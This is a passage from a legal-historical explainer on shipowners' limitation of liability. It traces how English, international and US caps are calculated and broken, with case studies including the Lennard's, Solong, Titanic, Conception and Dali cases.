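Gaskell points out that the two systems can apply together. If the bill of lading lists 400 cartons and the ship sinks, the merchant's claim is first reduced to 266,668 SDR, and the merchant then shares the per-ton fund with the other claimants. If the other established claims total 18.8 million SDR, the merchant receives about 72,000 SDR, or 6% of the value of the lenses.

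A package limit doesn't measure value either, since a carton of lenses and a carton of paper cups have the same limit. The shipper can bring the limit closer to the potential loss by declaring the cargo's value, which also lets the carrier charge for the extra risk. This only works between parties who deal with each other beforehand, so a shipowner cannot use it to raise the limit for a collision with another ship.

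### Harm with no connection to the cargo

Since 1813 the cap had covered collisions, where the loss depends on what the ship hits. A steamer carrying only ballast could sink a liner, and the size of its hold would not affect the damage, though a larger ship might do more harm because it is heavier.

Section 1 of the *Merchant Shipping (Liability of Shipowners and others) Act 1900* extended the property limit to loss or damage to "property or rights of any kind, whether on land or on water" caused by improper navigation or management of the ship. The fault condition stayed the same. Before the Act, the owner of a 5,000-ton steamer that wrecked a pier worth £200,000 owed the full sum. The Act capped that liability at £40,000, which the pier's owner had to share with the owner of any other ship the steamer damaged on the same occasion.

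In return, dock and harbour owners could limit their own liability to shipowners, and Gaskell notes that they still can, under rules that go back to the same Act. Their cap depends on the tonnage of the largest British ship to have been in the area in the previous five years. Here the tonnage is that of a ship the harbour might damage, so it gives at least a rough idea of how much damage the harbour could cause.

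By 1900 at the latest, Parliament was clearly not trying to match the cap to cargo. Today's Convention also covers harbour works, waterways, losses from delay and some infringements of rights. Modern ships can do harm that has little to do with their size. In December 2019 something cut the electricity cable between Sicily and Malta and blacked out Malta. Martinez Gutierrez writes that the evidence pointed to a tanker, the *Di Matteo*. If so, the loss depended on how much Malta relied on one cable, which could not be worked out from the tanker's register entry.

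### Inflation and the raising of limits

A cap set as a fixed sum per ton loses real value as prices rise. Parliament set the limit at £8 per ton in 1862, and that rate still applied in the *Theems* case of 1938. At 3% inflation, a fixed limit loses about a quarter of its purchasing power in ten years and 43% in nineteen. A ship's tonnage doesn't rise with prices, so claimants bear the shortfall.

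Martinez Gutierrez credits the SDR with protecting the limits from inflation, but the SDR is a basket of major currencies, so it protects claimants only if one currency collapses against the others. If prices rise in all of those currencies, the limit still buys less.

Governments have therefore had to raise the figures. For the 8,000-ton ship, the property limit was about 1.42 million SDR under the original 1976 Convention, 3.4 million under the 1996 Protocol and 5.134 million from 2015. According to Gaskell, inflation had already eroded the 1976 limits by the time they came into force in 1986, and the Protocol that replaced them did not take effect until 2004.

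The Protocol introduced a faster way to raise the caps without a new treaty each time. At least half of its member states must propose an increase, and IMO's Legal Committee can consider it six months after the proposal is circulated. Adoption takes a two-thirds majority of the member states present and voting. The increase counts as accepted after 18 months unless a quarter of the states object, and it comes into force 18 months after that. The committee cannot consider another increase until five years after the last one came into force.

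The committee must take into account past accidents and the damage they caused, changes in the value of money, and the effect on the cost of insurance. No increase may raise a limit above its 1996 level plus 6% a year, compounded, or above three times its 1996 level.

States have used the procedure once, after an accident off Queensland in 2009 cost more to clean up than the limit. IMO's *Report of the Legal Committee on the Work of Its Ninety-Ninth Session* (2012) records that Australia asked for an increase of 147%, the most the 6% rule permitted, while Japan proposed 45%, its estimate of inflation from 1996 to 2010.

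Supporters of the smaller increase cited P&I club figures showing that, since 2000, claims for spilled ship's fuel had exceeded the limits in only ten reported incidents, less than 2% of all reported claims. These supporters added that a cap must leave some claims partly unpaid, or liability would be unlimited. Those who wanted a larger increase replied that the committee should consider the amount of damage, not the number of incidents. They also wanted a margin for future inflation, because the new limits would have to last until at least 2023.

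The committee chose Japan's method, updated to 2012, and raised the limits by 51%. Whether that made up for inflation depends on which countries' prices are used. In an analysis submitted by Australia, the consultants KPMG put average inflation at 3.1% a year in the member states and 4.1% worldwide. Compounded from 1996 to 2012, those rates give increases of roughly 60% and 86%. Australia's proposed 147% increase was therefore considerably more than compensation for past inflation.

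When the United Kingdom was adopting the new figures, *Increases to the limits of liabilities under the IMO Convention* (2015), an opinion by the government's Regulatory Policy Committee, described them as only restoring the limits to their real value in 1996. This overstated the increase, which took no account of inflation in the three years before it came into force. Since November 2016, IMO's increases have taken effect automatically in British law, but a reduction would not.

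An increase in the limits does not apply in every state. Martinez Gutierrez counts 54 states that are still parties to the 1976 Convention, some of which are also parties to the Protocol. When the cable to Malta was cut, Malta applied the 2015 limits, while Singapore, where the *Di Matteo* was registered, applied those of 1976. For a ship of 8,000 tons, Malta's property limit would have been more than three times Singapore's.

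The 2015 figures are still in force. The International Union of Marine Insurance's *Report from the Legal Committee (LEG 111)* notes that the committee has since approved methods for collecting data on accidents and measuring changes in the value of money, but these do not raise any limit. The Protocol's ceilings would allow the present figures to roughly double, but Gaskell doubted in 2022 that enough states would propose an increase. By his count, 12 to 15 of the 63 members at the time were major ship-registering states known to resist higher limits, and up to 23 others rarely attended the committee. If the committee adopted an increase in 2027, it would come into force in 2030 at the earliest, eighteen years after the committee settled the present figures.

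## When the shipowner's own fault removes the protection

A claimant whose loss is far above the limit can recover all of it only by breaking the limit, which makes the owner liable for the full sum. Until the 1976 Convention came into force in 1986, an owner lost its protection under English statute through "actual fault or privity". The Convention's test is so much harder to meet that claimants in England appear to have met it only once.

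### The boilers of the *Edward Dawson*

If one person owns a ship, it is fairly clear which faults are the owner's own. But most shipowners are companies, which act only through people. A company would almost never keep its protection if every employee's fault counted as its own, and would never lose it if nobody's did. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, had to find a rule between these extremes in *Lennard's Carrying Co v Asiatic Petroleum* (1915).

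The *Edward Dawson* was a tank steamer with boilers dating from 1896. In February 1911 a surveyor extended its certificate for a year, on condition that the boilers ran at 130 pounds of pressure instead of 160. That summer the company chartering the ship wrote to the owner that something was greatly wrong with the engines and boilers. The owner ordered new boilers for November and kept the ship at sea with the old ones. A foreman repaired the existing leaks, but nobody told him or the ship's superintendent about the complaint.

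At Novorossisk, the ship loaded 2,011 tons of benzine for Rotterdam. The boilers had leaked so much salt water that the crew spent two days cutting out the salt. By the time the ship reached the English Channel, salt had put two of its six furnaces out of use. In the North Sea it met a gale, another boiler tube burst, and the ship lacked the power to hold its position against the wind. It drifted aground, benzine escaped from its damaged tanks, and the vapour reached the boiler fires. The explosion destroyed the ship and its cargo.

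The cargo loss was £13,500. The shipowner relied on the 1894 Act's exemption for fire, which had the same fault condition as the cap, so later courts applied the ruling to both.

The owner, Lennard's Carrying Co, had left a second company, John M. Lennard & Sons, to run the ship. John M. Lennard was a director of the first company and managing director of the second, and the ship's register named him as the person in charge of managing it. The owner's lawyers argued that any fault of Lennard's was only an agent's fault, and that a company was personally at fault only if its board was. They compared the company to someone who held a one sixty-fourth share in an old sailing ship and took no part in running it. They said the exemption existed to protect such owners.

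Lord Haldane, who gave the main judgment, replied that Parliament could not have meant to exempt every owner that was a company. Since a company is an abstraction, a court has to look for whoever is "the directing mind and will of the corporation", which may be the board or someone with equal authority. Only their fault counts as the company's own, not that of an ordinary servant or agent.

Lennard never gave evidence. The only witness on how the company worked was its secretary, and the company did not produce its articles of association, which might have shown what powers Lennard had. The Lords held that whoever claims the exemption has to prove that it applies. On the evidence, Lennard had known about the state of the boilers or could have found out, and the company had failed to show that his fault was not its own.

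The owner in Lennard's Carrying Co v Asiatic Petroleum lost because it had the burden of proving that it was not at fault and failed to do so, though lawyers remember the case for the "directing mind" doctrine. Lord Dunedin was inclined to think that Lennard represented the company but found it unnecessary to decide.

### What a careful owner had to do

Lennard had warning of a defect, but in later cases the managers on land knew nothing of the danger, and claimants argued that they should have known.

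The *Lady Gwendolen* belonged to the brewer Guinness, which ran ships as a sideline. The ship's master took it at full speed through dense fog in the channel leading to Liverpool, glancing at the radar only now and then, and sank the anchored *Freshfield*. Guinness admitted liability and asked for the cap. According to the CML CMI Database, the Court of Appeal refused because the company's marine superintendent had paid too little attention to how the master navigated in fog and had not raised the matter with the owner. The court also blamed the ship's registered manager, the head of the traffic department and the board members.

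The court judged the managers by an objective standard, asking what an efficient shipowner would have done. A brewery that chose to run ships had to manage them as well as a shipping company would. The court also accepted that the fault of someone below the board, such as the head of the department that ran the ships, could count as the company's own fault.

But the court rejected a broader argument from the *Freshfield*'s side that safe navigation in fog was so important that an owner who delegated it was personally at fault whenever the delegate failed. The court called this constructive fault, which makes an owner liable for the damage but leaves the cap in place. If the argument had succeeded, the cap would have been of little use to owners in collisions, because a navigator is usually to blame.

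In *The Marion* (1984), the House of Lords extended the duty to supervise. A tanker anchoring off Teesside had fouled an oil pipeline on the seabed while its master was using an out-of-date chart that did not show the pipeline. The owner had handed the running of the ship to a management company, and in such cases, Gaskell explains, English courts look for fault among that company's senior people instead. Its managing director had left the charts to the ship's masters, with no proper system for checking that they kept them up to date. An inspection report had already warned about the *Marion*'s charts. It reached the office but not the managing director, who had failed to tell his staff what to bring to his attention while he was away. The Lords treated both failures as the owner's actual fault.

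In *The Empire Jamaica*, a case from the 1950s, the House of Lords let a shipowner keep its cap even though the owner had knowingly sent a ship to sea with an officer who lacked the certificate required by law. The officer's carelessness on watch caused a collision. But he was experienced, the owner had good reason to think him competent, and the missing certificate had not contributed to the collision. An owner's fault therefore removed the cap only if it helped to cause the loss, and an owner could trust a competent officer to do his job.

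An owner that wanted the cap had to show that it had supervised its ships properly, and a manager's ignorance could itself be the fault that removed the cap. Gaskell writes that, over nearly a century of these disputes, owners often found it difficult to prove that their management was blameless.

### Higher limits in exchange for a safer cap

A 1957 international convention kept the English wording. By the 1970s shipowners and their P&I clubs wanted to replace that wording, because an insurer that cannot tell whether a cap will apply has to allow for the uncapped loss.

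An English judge, Baker (2026), reviewed the drafting records half a century later in *MS "Solong" Schiffahrtsgesellschaft mbH & Co KG & Anor v Samskip Multimodal*. The records show a deliberate trade of higher limits for a cap that was harder to break. The drafters objected that simple negligence was enough to defeat the old cap. A commentary on their draft predicted that a cap that was harder to break "should make possible a significant raise of the limits of liability". A committee later explained that insurers could cover higher sums if claimants could not regularly get past the limit.

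Gaskell notes that a 1974 draft would also have removed the cap for an owner's "own gross negligence", but the 1976 conference that adopted the Convention rejected this. Delegates also discussed a safeguard in case the new limits proved too low, but never agreed on one.

IMO says the limits rose by up to 250 or 300% in some cases. Gaskell calculates increases of up to 700% for small vessels such as tugs and between 200% and 400% for others. He warns that no single figure can be given because the method of measuring tonnage also changed.

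Whether claimants gained depends on the size of their losses. Someone with a loss between the old limit and the new one could now recover it without litigating how the owner ran its business. Someone with a loss many times the new limit got a larger partial payment but gave up most of the chance of recovering everything. The exchange has become worse for claimants over time, because inflation reduces the value of the limits without making them easier to break.

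### Article 4

The new test is in Article 4 of the Convention. An owner loses the cap only if the claimant proves that the owner's "personal act or omission" caused the loss, and that the owner either intended to cause such loss or acted "recklessly and with knowledge that such loss would probably result".

The word "personal" means that a shipowner does not lose its cap because the crew was reckless. The drafters borrowed much of the wording from a 1955 convention on air transport, under which an airline lost its cap if its "servants or agents" were reckless in the course of their work. They left those words out for ships, and the 1976 conference rejected proposals to add the captain and crew. Baker confirms that the shipowner keeps its cap even if the captain damages something on purpose, unless the captain is also an owner.

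Article 4 does not specify whose acts count as the personal acts of a company. English courts still look for a directing mind but, following the 1995 case *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia v Securities Commission*, they ask whose act or knowledge the particular rule was meant to treat as the company's. Gaskell thinks the recklessness of a junior manager or superintendent may not be enough to remove the protection, unless the owner has left all the decisions to that person. The test may differ in other countries. He cites Korean Supreme Court decisions suggesting that it may be much easier to look further down the ranks of a small or informally run company.

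Under Article 4, recklessness removes the cap only if the person also knew that the loss would probably result. Knowing that it was possible is not enough. In *Lennard's* it was enough that the manager had the means of finding out, but under Article 4 the cap still applies if the manager should have known and did not.

The owners in the older cases would probably have kept their protection under this test. The managers of the *Lady Gwendolen* had neglected the use of radar in fog, and the *Marion*'s managing director had never seen the warning about its charts. Nothing suggests that any of them expected a collision or a broken pipeline. Lennard is a harder case, since his company had received the complaint and ordered new boilers. But a claimant would now have to prove that he realised the ship would probably be lost, and his silence in court would not settle the matter against the owner.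 (The *Merchant Shipping Act 1995* applies the same test to the exemption for fire.)

The lawyers in Baker's case found only three English cases in which a claimant had got past the first stage, where a court can dismiss a weak argument without a trial.

In *The Saint Jacques II* (2002), one of a fishing boat's owners was also its skipper. To get ahead of his competitors, he had repeatedly taken it through a shipping lane in the Dover Strait in flagrant breach of the collision rules, until it hit another vessel. The judge thought a trial might show that the skipper knew a collision was probable, but also took the opposite argument seriously. In *Holyhead Marina v Farrer* (2020), a storm had wrecked boats at a marina, and the marina relied on the liability cap for harbour owners. The judge thought it "most improbable" that the boats' owners could prove the necessary knowledge, but only just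 allowed them to try.

A claimant won only in *The Atlantik Confidence* (2016). The judge found that the master and chief engineer had deliberately sunk the ship at the request of the man who controlled the company that owned it. Because that man intended the cargo to be lost along with the ship, the company could not limit its liability for the cargo.

### Where insurance ends

Courts in other countries have applied the test less strictly. After the tanker *Prestige* caused heavy oil pollution off Spain and France in 2002, the Spanish Supreme Court held that the owner had lost its cap because the master had been reckless. That cap came from a separate convention on oil pollution, which has a very similar test. Shipowners and their insurers then asked the IMO for a common interpretation of the test in its conventions.

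In December 2021, states at the International Maritime Organization's Assembly adopted a resolution interpreting the test for breaking the liability cap. The resolution describes the cap as "virtually unbreakable". Under its interpretation, an owner loses the cap only if its own fault is worse than gross negligence, comparable to wilful misconduct, and so serious "that insurability ends". The conduct of the master, crew and other servants is irrelevant.

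Under the Marine Insurance Act 1906, an insurer does not have to pay for a loss caused by the wilful misconduct of the person it insures. If the conduct that removes an owner's cap also meets this test, the owner becomes liable for the full loss and its insurer can refuse to pay. A liability insurer can then treat the cap as the most it will have to pay for claims subject to it. A claimant who breaks the cap can claim the full loss, but from a company that may have no insurance for it. If that company's only ship has sunk, the claim may be worth less than a share of the limitation fund.

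Under the old test, by contrast, an owner lost its cap through ordinary negligence, which liability insurance commonly covers. Claimants who defeated the cap could therefore collect more from the insurer.

The resolution's legal force is open to some doubt. Courts interpreting a treaty take account of a later agreement among all its parties, but three of the parties, Niue, Samoa and Syria, were absent in 2021. According to Gaskell, Japan had told IMO's Legal Committee that an interpretation without every party's support would not qualify as such an agreement. Gaskell still expected the resolution to influence courts. Baker went further and treated it as authoritative, inferring from the three states' silence that they had accepted it. Neither side in his case had argued otherwise.

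It also leaves open who counts as the owner. During the drafting, the Netherlands pointed out that an owner's decision to employ a reckless crew might matter even if the crew's own recklessness did not. Gaskell and Baker both accept this. A company could lose its cap if a director recklessly kept on a captain known to navigate dangerously and realised that the kind of loss that occurred would probably follow.

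### The *Solong*

Claimants tried an argument of this kind after a collision off the Humber on 10 March 2025. The container ship *Solong*, travelling at about 16 knots, hit the side of the *Stena Immaculate*, an anchored tanker carrying more than 220,000 barrels of jet fuel. The fuel caught fire and Mark Pernia, a sailor on the *Solong*, died.

The *Solong* had been heading straight for the tanker for more than half an hour, since the tanker first came within radar range. Its captain, Vladimir Motin, was alone on the bridge and neither slowed nor turned. Visibility in the area was patchy, between a quarter of a nautical mile and two miles, and neither ship had a dedicated lookout on the bridge, according to the *Interim report on the investigation of the collision* (2025) from MAIB, the British government's marine accident investigators. Pernia, the standby lookout, was greasing equipment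 at the bow, and Motin had not called him to the bridge. A jury convicted Motin of gross negligence manslaughter in February 2026. He received a six-year sentence, as gCaptain's *UK Court Upholds Virtually Unbreakable Liability Shield in Solong Stena Immaculate Collision* reports.

The *Solong*'s owners admitted that their captain had grossly failed in his duties, and applied to limit their liability. The Maritime Executive's *UK Permits Liabilities Limitation in Solong-Stena Immaculate 2025 Allision* puts the cap at around $20 million. That figure is right only as the sum of two separate limits. MAIB gives the *Solong*'s gross tonnage as 7,852, so the limit is 10,089,216 SDR for death and injury and 5,044,608 SDR for other claims. Together they are about 15.1 million SDR, or $20.2 million at the rate for 3 December 2026 in IMF's *Currency units per SDR for December 2026* (2026). Damage to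 the tanker falls under the limit for other claims, about $6.7 million, which the tanker's side has to share with everyone else who lost property. The tanker's owner and charterer said that the tanker was a constructive total loss, meaning that it was too badly damaged to be worth repairing.

They argued that the *Solong*'s owners had lost the right to cap their liability. They said the way Motin ran the ship made it unseaworthy, and someone in senior management must have known this, realised that a collision was likely and done nothing. The *Solong*'s owners asked the court to reject this defence without a trial, and Baker decided their application on 22 May 2026.

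The owners' first argument was that the words "such loss" meant the very loss that had occurred, so the claimants would have to prove that management knew the *Solong* would probably hit the *Stena Immaculate* in particular. The tanker's side said it was enough to know that the *Solong* would probably hit some other vessel.

Baker agreed with the tanker's side, using the example of an owner who orders a captain to ram another boat in a dispute over fishing rights. On the owners' reading, this owner would keep the cap unless he knew in advance which boat the captain would hit. Baker saw no reason for the cap to depend on that, especially as the owner would be uninsurable either way. An English appeal judge had preferred the owners' narrower reading in *The Leerort* (2001), and several textbooks cite that case as settling the point, but Baker showed that the court had not needed to decide it.

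The claimants still lost because they could not connect the danger on board with anyone whose knowledge counted as the company's. They pointed to the ship's designated person ashore, a role that international safety rules require to link a ship with its company's top management. Baker answered that reporting to the decision-makers does not in itself make someone one of them.

Baker then considered the senior managers of Ernst Russ AG, a Hamburg company that manages 26 ships and controls the group the *Solong*'s owners belong to. The owners' lawyer had conceded that recklessness by either of the company's two chief officers would count against the owners, although Jensen, Lehmann and James, in *Admiralty Court strikes out limitation defence in Solong v Samskip*, write that Baker identified the two men as directing minds. The concession did not help the claimants, because they had no evidence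 that either man knew about Motin's practices. Baker called the idea that senior managers had knowingly taken such a risk "inherently fanciful".

The claimants answered that only the owners knew what had been reported to head office, and asked for the case to continue at least until the owners had disclosed their documents. Baker refused because a claimant needs some basis for an accusation before it can search the other side's files for proof. Otherwise, any claimant could weaken the cap by threatening an owner with an expensive investigation. But the refusal is hard on claimants, because the documents they cannot see may be the only evidence of what senior managers knew.

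Public investigations may not help them much either. MAIB was still examining watchkeeping, fatigue management and other practices on both ships when Baker gave judgment. Its interim report is, by its own terms, inadmissible in court proceedings to decide who is liable.

The owner in *Lennard's* lost its protection because evidence from inside the company was missing, whereas in the *Solong* case the same gap deprived the claimants of their chance to break the cap. Under the old test, the *Solong*'s owners would have had to produce records and witnesses to prove that they had properly supervised how Motin kept watch, and they might have succeeded.

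| | "Actual fault or privity" | Article 4 of the 1976 Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Whose fault counts | The owner's own; for a company, that of its directing mind, which could include the head of the department running its ships | The owner's own; for a company, usually that of its top management |
| What degree of fault | Negligence, including poor supervision | Intent, or recklessness with actual knowledge that such loss would probably result |
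| Who has to prove it | The owner must prove that it was not at fault | The claimant must prove that the owner was at fault |
| How often the cap falls | Fairly often in contested cases, as in *The Lady Gwendolen* and *The Marion* | One known case in England, *The Atlantik Confidence* |

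## Accidents that cost far more than the ship and its cargo

In the *Solong* case, the tanker's side has to share about $6.7 million for what it describes as the total loss of a ship. Ships can also wreck things worth far more than any ship, such as a coastline or a highway bridge, and then the cap largely determines how much the victims recover unless they can break it. The United States has the most extreme limits because its law still ties the cap to the ship's value, a method Parliament abandoned in 1862, and uses the value after the accident.

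### The American Act of 1851

Congress passed the Limitation of Liability Act because it feared that American shipping was losing ground to foreign rivals, especially England, where shipowners' liability was already capped. Stevenson, in *The Limitation of Liability Act and DIVE BOAT Act's Impacts*, adds that people rich enough to build ships were reluctant to risk their money on voyages they could not supervise.

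An owner's liability under the Act stops at the value of the ship plus the freight due for that voyage. The court values both at the end of the voyage, so a worse accident tends to leave less money for its victims. Suppose a ship worth $50 million runs down a ferry. If the ship reaches port with $10 million of damage, its owner owes up to $40 million plus the freight. If the collision sinks the ship, the owner owes at most the freight.

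Congress later softened this rule for deaths and injuries. *US Limitation of Liability Act* (Holloway, 2026) describes a separate fund of $420 per gross ton that covers those claims when the ship's value is too low to pay them. American law therefore also has a per-ton limit, but it applies only to harm to people and excludes tugs, tankers, fishing vessels and yachts.

The fault condition resembles the old English one. According to Witherington's *The Bridge is Falling*, all claimants have to bring their claims in one federal court, where they must first prove that negligence or an unseaworthy ship caused the accident. If they fail, the owner owes nothing. If they succeed, the owner has to prove that the fault occurred without its "privity or knowledge".

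For a company, this can be harder to prove than it was in England. *Without Limits?*, a commentary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, explains that the knowledge of a supervising employee on shore can count as the company's own. But an owner does not have to take every possible precaution. Patel (2025), in *The Infamous "Titanic" Law and the Key Bridge Collapse*, describes the *Gulf Shore*, a fishing vessel that hit an oil platform while a faulty refrigeration system distracted its crew. The owner could have written better procedures for avoiding collisions, but the courts blamed the crew's mistake and let the owner keep its cap.

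American courts allowed owners to limit their liability in 14 of 57 cases between 1961 and 1976, 11 of 28 between 1976 and 1982, and 17 of 37 between 1982 and 1996, according to Stevenson. These figures leave out cases that the parties settled before a ruling, including the two most famous, the *Titanic* and the *Dali*. Owners still invoke the Act. The owners of a tanker that had hit a docked river cruise ship did so in New Orleans in November 2026, as The Maritime Executive's *Judge Denies Release of Tanker as Owners Seek to Limit Liabilities* reports.

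### The *Titanic*

The *Titanic* sank in 1912, killing about 1,500 people. The limit on its owner's liability under American law was about $92,000, based on the value of the lifeboats, which were all that remained of the ship, plus the fares and freight for the voyage. Patel puts the total claims for deaths, injuries and lost cargo at $16 million.

English law would have allowed the victims far more, because its cap of £15 per ton did not depend on what was left of the ship. Gaskell estimates that cap at about £550,000, roughly $2.7 million at the time. The ship was British, and the English statute was an exhibit in the American case, reproduced in Titanic Inquiry's *Limitation of Liability Hearings*. But the Supreme Court ruled in 1914 that the ship's owner, the White Star Line, could use the American limit in an American court. The company then settled for $664,000.

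| | Amount | Share of the American claims |
|---|---|---|
| American limit | $92,000 | 0.6% |
| Settlement | $664,000 | 4% |
| English limit | $2.7 million | 17% |
| Claims | $16 million | 100% |

The 17% is a maximum, since anyone who claimed in England would have shared the same fund.

The *Titanic* claimants settled before the final trial, so Patel goes too far in counting the case among those in which an owner established that it had no privity or knowledge. The owner paid about seven times the limit, perhaps because it risked losing the cap at trial. Even so, the claimants received only about four cents per dollar claimed, and the low limit must have weakened their position.

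### The *Conception*

The dive boat *Conception* was anchored off California on 2 September 2019 when a crew member discovered a large fire at about 3 a.m. The fire kept five of the crew from reaching the bunkroom below deck, and all 34 people there died. Federal investigators blamed the operator for failing to supervise its crew, who had not kept the required night patrols.

Within days, the owners asked a court to limit their liability to the value of the boat, which was zero because it had burned and sunk. Holloway points out that the fund of $420 per gross ton still applied. For a boat of under 100 tons, that is less than $42,000, or about $1,200 for each person killed. The 1976 Convention, which the United States has never joined, sets a limit of 175,000 SDR for each passenger the ship is certified to carry. Even if the boat had been certified for only the 33 passengers on board, that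 limit would have been about $7.7 million.

The owners might well have lost their cap, given what the investigators found, but Congress changed the law anyway. In December 2022 it removed the cap only for small passenger vessels. The amendment covers vessels of under 100 gross tons that carry up to 49 passengers on an overnight domestic voyage or up to 150 on other trips, as well as some old wooden boats. A broader bill, which would have repealed the main parts of the 1851 Act, passed the House of Representatives in 2010 but stalled in the Senate.

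This boundary has odd effects. Holloway describes an injury on a 54-foot commuter ferry that could carry 101 passengers but had only one on board at the time. The statute defines a small passenger vessel partly as one carrying more than six passengers, so the court held that the amendment did not apply. It allowed the owner to limit its liability, although the same ferry would have had no cap with a normal load of commuters.

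Some operators' insurance premiums have risen two- to fivefold, according to the Diving Equipment and Marketing Association, which Stevenson cites. The association reports increases of $40,000 for an operator in Hawaii and $160,000 for one in Florida. It is campaigning to restore the cap for boats on day trips, so it has a reason to choose striking examples. Insurers may also have raised their prices because they learned from the fire how many people could die on one small boat. Still, the increases suggest that insurers had been counting on the cap.

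### The *Torrey Canyon* and the oil conventions

In March 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran onto a reef off Cornwall and spilled nearly 120,000 tons of crude oil. Britain and France spent millions of pounds cleaning it up. The owner asked a New York court to apply the 1851 Act, which limited the owner's liability to $50, the value of one surviving lifeboat.

Stevenson writes that the owner limited its liability to this sum. But Britain had another of the owner's tankers arrested in Singapore, and in 1969 the owner settled with the two governments for £3 million, then worth $7.2 million, or 144,000 times the limit. The governments recovered this money because they could seize a valuable ship in a country that did not apply the American rule, which most victims of an oil spill could not have done.

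Governments responded with separate rules for oil. Under the Civil Liability Convention of 1969, the owner of a tanker is strictly liable for oil pollution, with a few exceptions such as war and sabotage. An owner whose ship carries more than 2,000 tons of oil as cargo must have insurance or similar security, and victims can sue the insurer directly. In exchange, the convention caps the owner's liability, still based on the ship's tonnage. The cap is currently 4.51 million SDR for the first 5,000 tons and 631 SDR for each further ton, up to a maximum of 89.77 million SDR.

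For a tanker of 61,000 tons, about the size of the *Torrey Canyon*, the cap is:

4,510,000 + (56,000 × 631) = 39,846,000 SDR

This is not much higher than the general property limit, which has been 32.5 million SDR for a ship of that size under the 1976 Convention since the 2015 increase. Most of the additional money for victims comes from the oil industry.

A second convention, adopted in 1971, set up a fund that pays when the owner's share is too small. Companies that receive more than 150,000 tons of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a year finance the fund in proportion to the amount they receive. The fund raises the total available for one spill to 203 million SDR, or about $270 million, including the owner's share. In states that have joined a supplementary fund, the total is 750 million SDR, or about $1 billion.

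A ship's tonnage therefore determines how much its owner pays but not how much the victims can recover. If a 5,000-ton tanker causes a very expensive spill, its owner and insurer pay 4.51 million SDR, and the oil receivers can pay the rest of the 203 million. Under the 1851 Act, victims could recover only the value of whatever remained of the ship.

The 1976 Convention excludes pollution claims covered by the Civil Liability Convention, and nuclear damage where another convention or a national law governs liability for it. Oil pollution and most nuclear accidents still have liability caps of their own. The 1976 Convention also excludes claims by salvors, so a crew that rescues a ship need not share a limited fund with that ship's victims. It excludes claims by the owner's own employees if the law governing their contracts sets a higher limit or none. A state may also exclude the cost of removing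 wrecks.

### The *Dali*

The oil conventions do not cover damage such as the collapse of Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge. The container ship *Dali* was leaving Baltimore early on 26 March 2024 when it lost power twice within four minutes and hit one of the bridge's supports. The collapse killed six construction workers and injured two others, and the wreckage blocked the main shipping channel until June.

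Within a week of the accident, the ship's owner, Grace Ocean, and its manager, Synergy Marine, asked a federal court to cap their liability. According to *Singaporean firm whose ship took down the Baltimore bridge* (Kunzelman and Boone, 2024), the companies valued the ship at up to $90 million and the freight at $1.1 million. They subtracted at least $28 million for repairs and $19.5 million for salvage, which left a limit of $43.6 million. (Later documents give $43.7 million.) Deducting salvage, a cost of dealing with the accident, reduced the money available to its victims.

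Federal prosecutors estimated the economic loss at $5 billion or more, so the limit would have covered less than 1% of it. The separate fund for deaths and injuries could have provided as much as about $40 million more, based on the *Dali*'s gross tonnage of about 95,000.

A cap based on tonnage would not have changed much. Squire Patton Boggs notes that the 1976 Convention can produce a larger fund than American law, but the Convention's limit for property damage by a ship of the *Dali*'s size is only about 44.1 million SDR, or $59 million.

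Witherington proposes a much higher rate of $3,000 per ton, taken from the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which replaced the 1851 Act for oil spills in American waters. He calculates that the *Dali*'s limit would have been $585 million, but he multiplies the rate by the ship's estimated loaded weight of 195,000 metric tons. The Oil Pollution Act applies the rate to gross tonnage, which would give a limit of $285 million.

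| Rule or payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| 1851 Act, ship's value after the accident | $43.7 million |
| 1976 Convention, limit for property | $59 million |
| $3,000 per gross ton | $285 million |
| Settlement with Maryland | $2.25 billion |

The cost of an accident like this depends mostly on what the ship hits. Paying for the bridge would have required a rate of more than $20,000 per ton. Applied to every ship, that rate would have given a 5,000-ton coaster a limit of over $100 million.

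### Why the companies paid more than the limit

The companies settled with the federal government in October 2024 for $102 million of the $103 million it had sought, according to KSL's *Judge approves shipping companies' $102M settlement with DOJ over Baltimore bridge collapse*. They settled with Maryland in principle on 9 April 2026 and in final form on 12 May. Maryland Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Announces Final Settlement with Owners and Operators* (2026) gives the amount as $2.25 billion. The companies also agreed to pay the state's insurer $350 million, according to the ABA Journal. The three settlements total about $2.7 billion, or 62 times the limit.

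A trial on whether the companies could use the cap was due to begin on 1 June. The companies settled with the injured and the families of the dead just before the trial, on terms neither side has announced. Judge James Bredar postponed the trial on the morning it was to open, according to The Daily Record's *Judge pauses Key Bridge collapse trial* (2026). No court has therefore decided whether the cap applied.

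The public record does not show why the companies paid so much more than the limit they had asked for. Their spokesperson told the ABA Journal only that the agreements were a "significant step" towards resolving complex litigation. None of the settlements contains an admission of wrongdoing.

The most likely explanation is that they might have lost the cap at trial. They would have had to prove that no one whose knowledge counted as theirs knew about the faults that caused the accident. Federal investigators had traced the first blackout to a loose wire and concluded that the disaster was preventable. Synergy would also have had to show that it qualified for the cap, because the Act protects owners, and a manager counts as one only if it has enough control over the ship. Bredar had left that question for the trial.

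The risk grew on 8 April, the day before the settlement in principle, when a federal grand jury indicted two Synergy companies and the *Dali*'s shore-based superintendent. According to the indictment, summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Foreign Operators and Technical Superintendent of M/V Dali Indicted*, the defendants had relied on a flushing pump to supply fuel to two of the ship's four generators. The pump could not restart by itself after a blackout, so the ship lost power again. Prosecutors also allege that the superintendent lied when he told investigators he did not know the pump was used this way.

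If he did know, a court could have treated his knowledge as Synergy's. Lawyers for the city and county of Baltimore argued that a conviction would prevent both companies from using the cap (The Maritime Executive, *Dali Civil Trial Delayed to Consider Legal Issue After Most Claims Settle*, 2026). But the indictment contains only allegations, and prosecutors did not charge Grace Ocean. It remained sealed until 12 May, so it is unclear whether the companies knew about it when they reached the agreement in April.

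The two sides also seem to have bargained over the available insurance more than over the $43.7 million. The P&I clubs estimate their loss from the accident at $2.8 billion or more, the largest in their history, according to Container News' *Dali owners settle USD 2.25 billion Maryland claim*. Witherington reports that the clubs jointly buy cover of up to $3.1 billion per ship. Without the cap, a court could have awarded more than this cover. Maryland says it examined the companies' resources and insurance limits and concluded that it could not recover more from them.

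The companies may also get some of the money back. WCBM's *Dali companies could get money back under $2.25B MD settlement* (2026) reports that they will receive half of whatever Maryland recovers from the shipbuilder above the first $50 million.

### Robins Dry Dock and lost earnings

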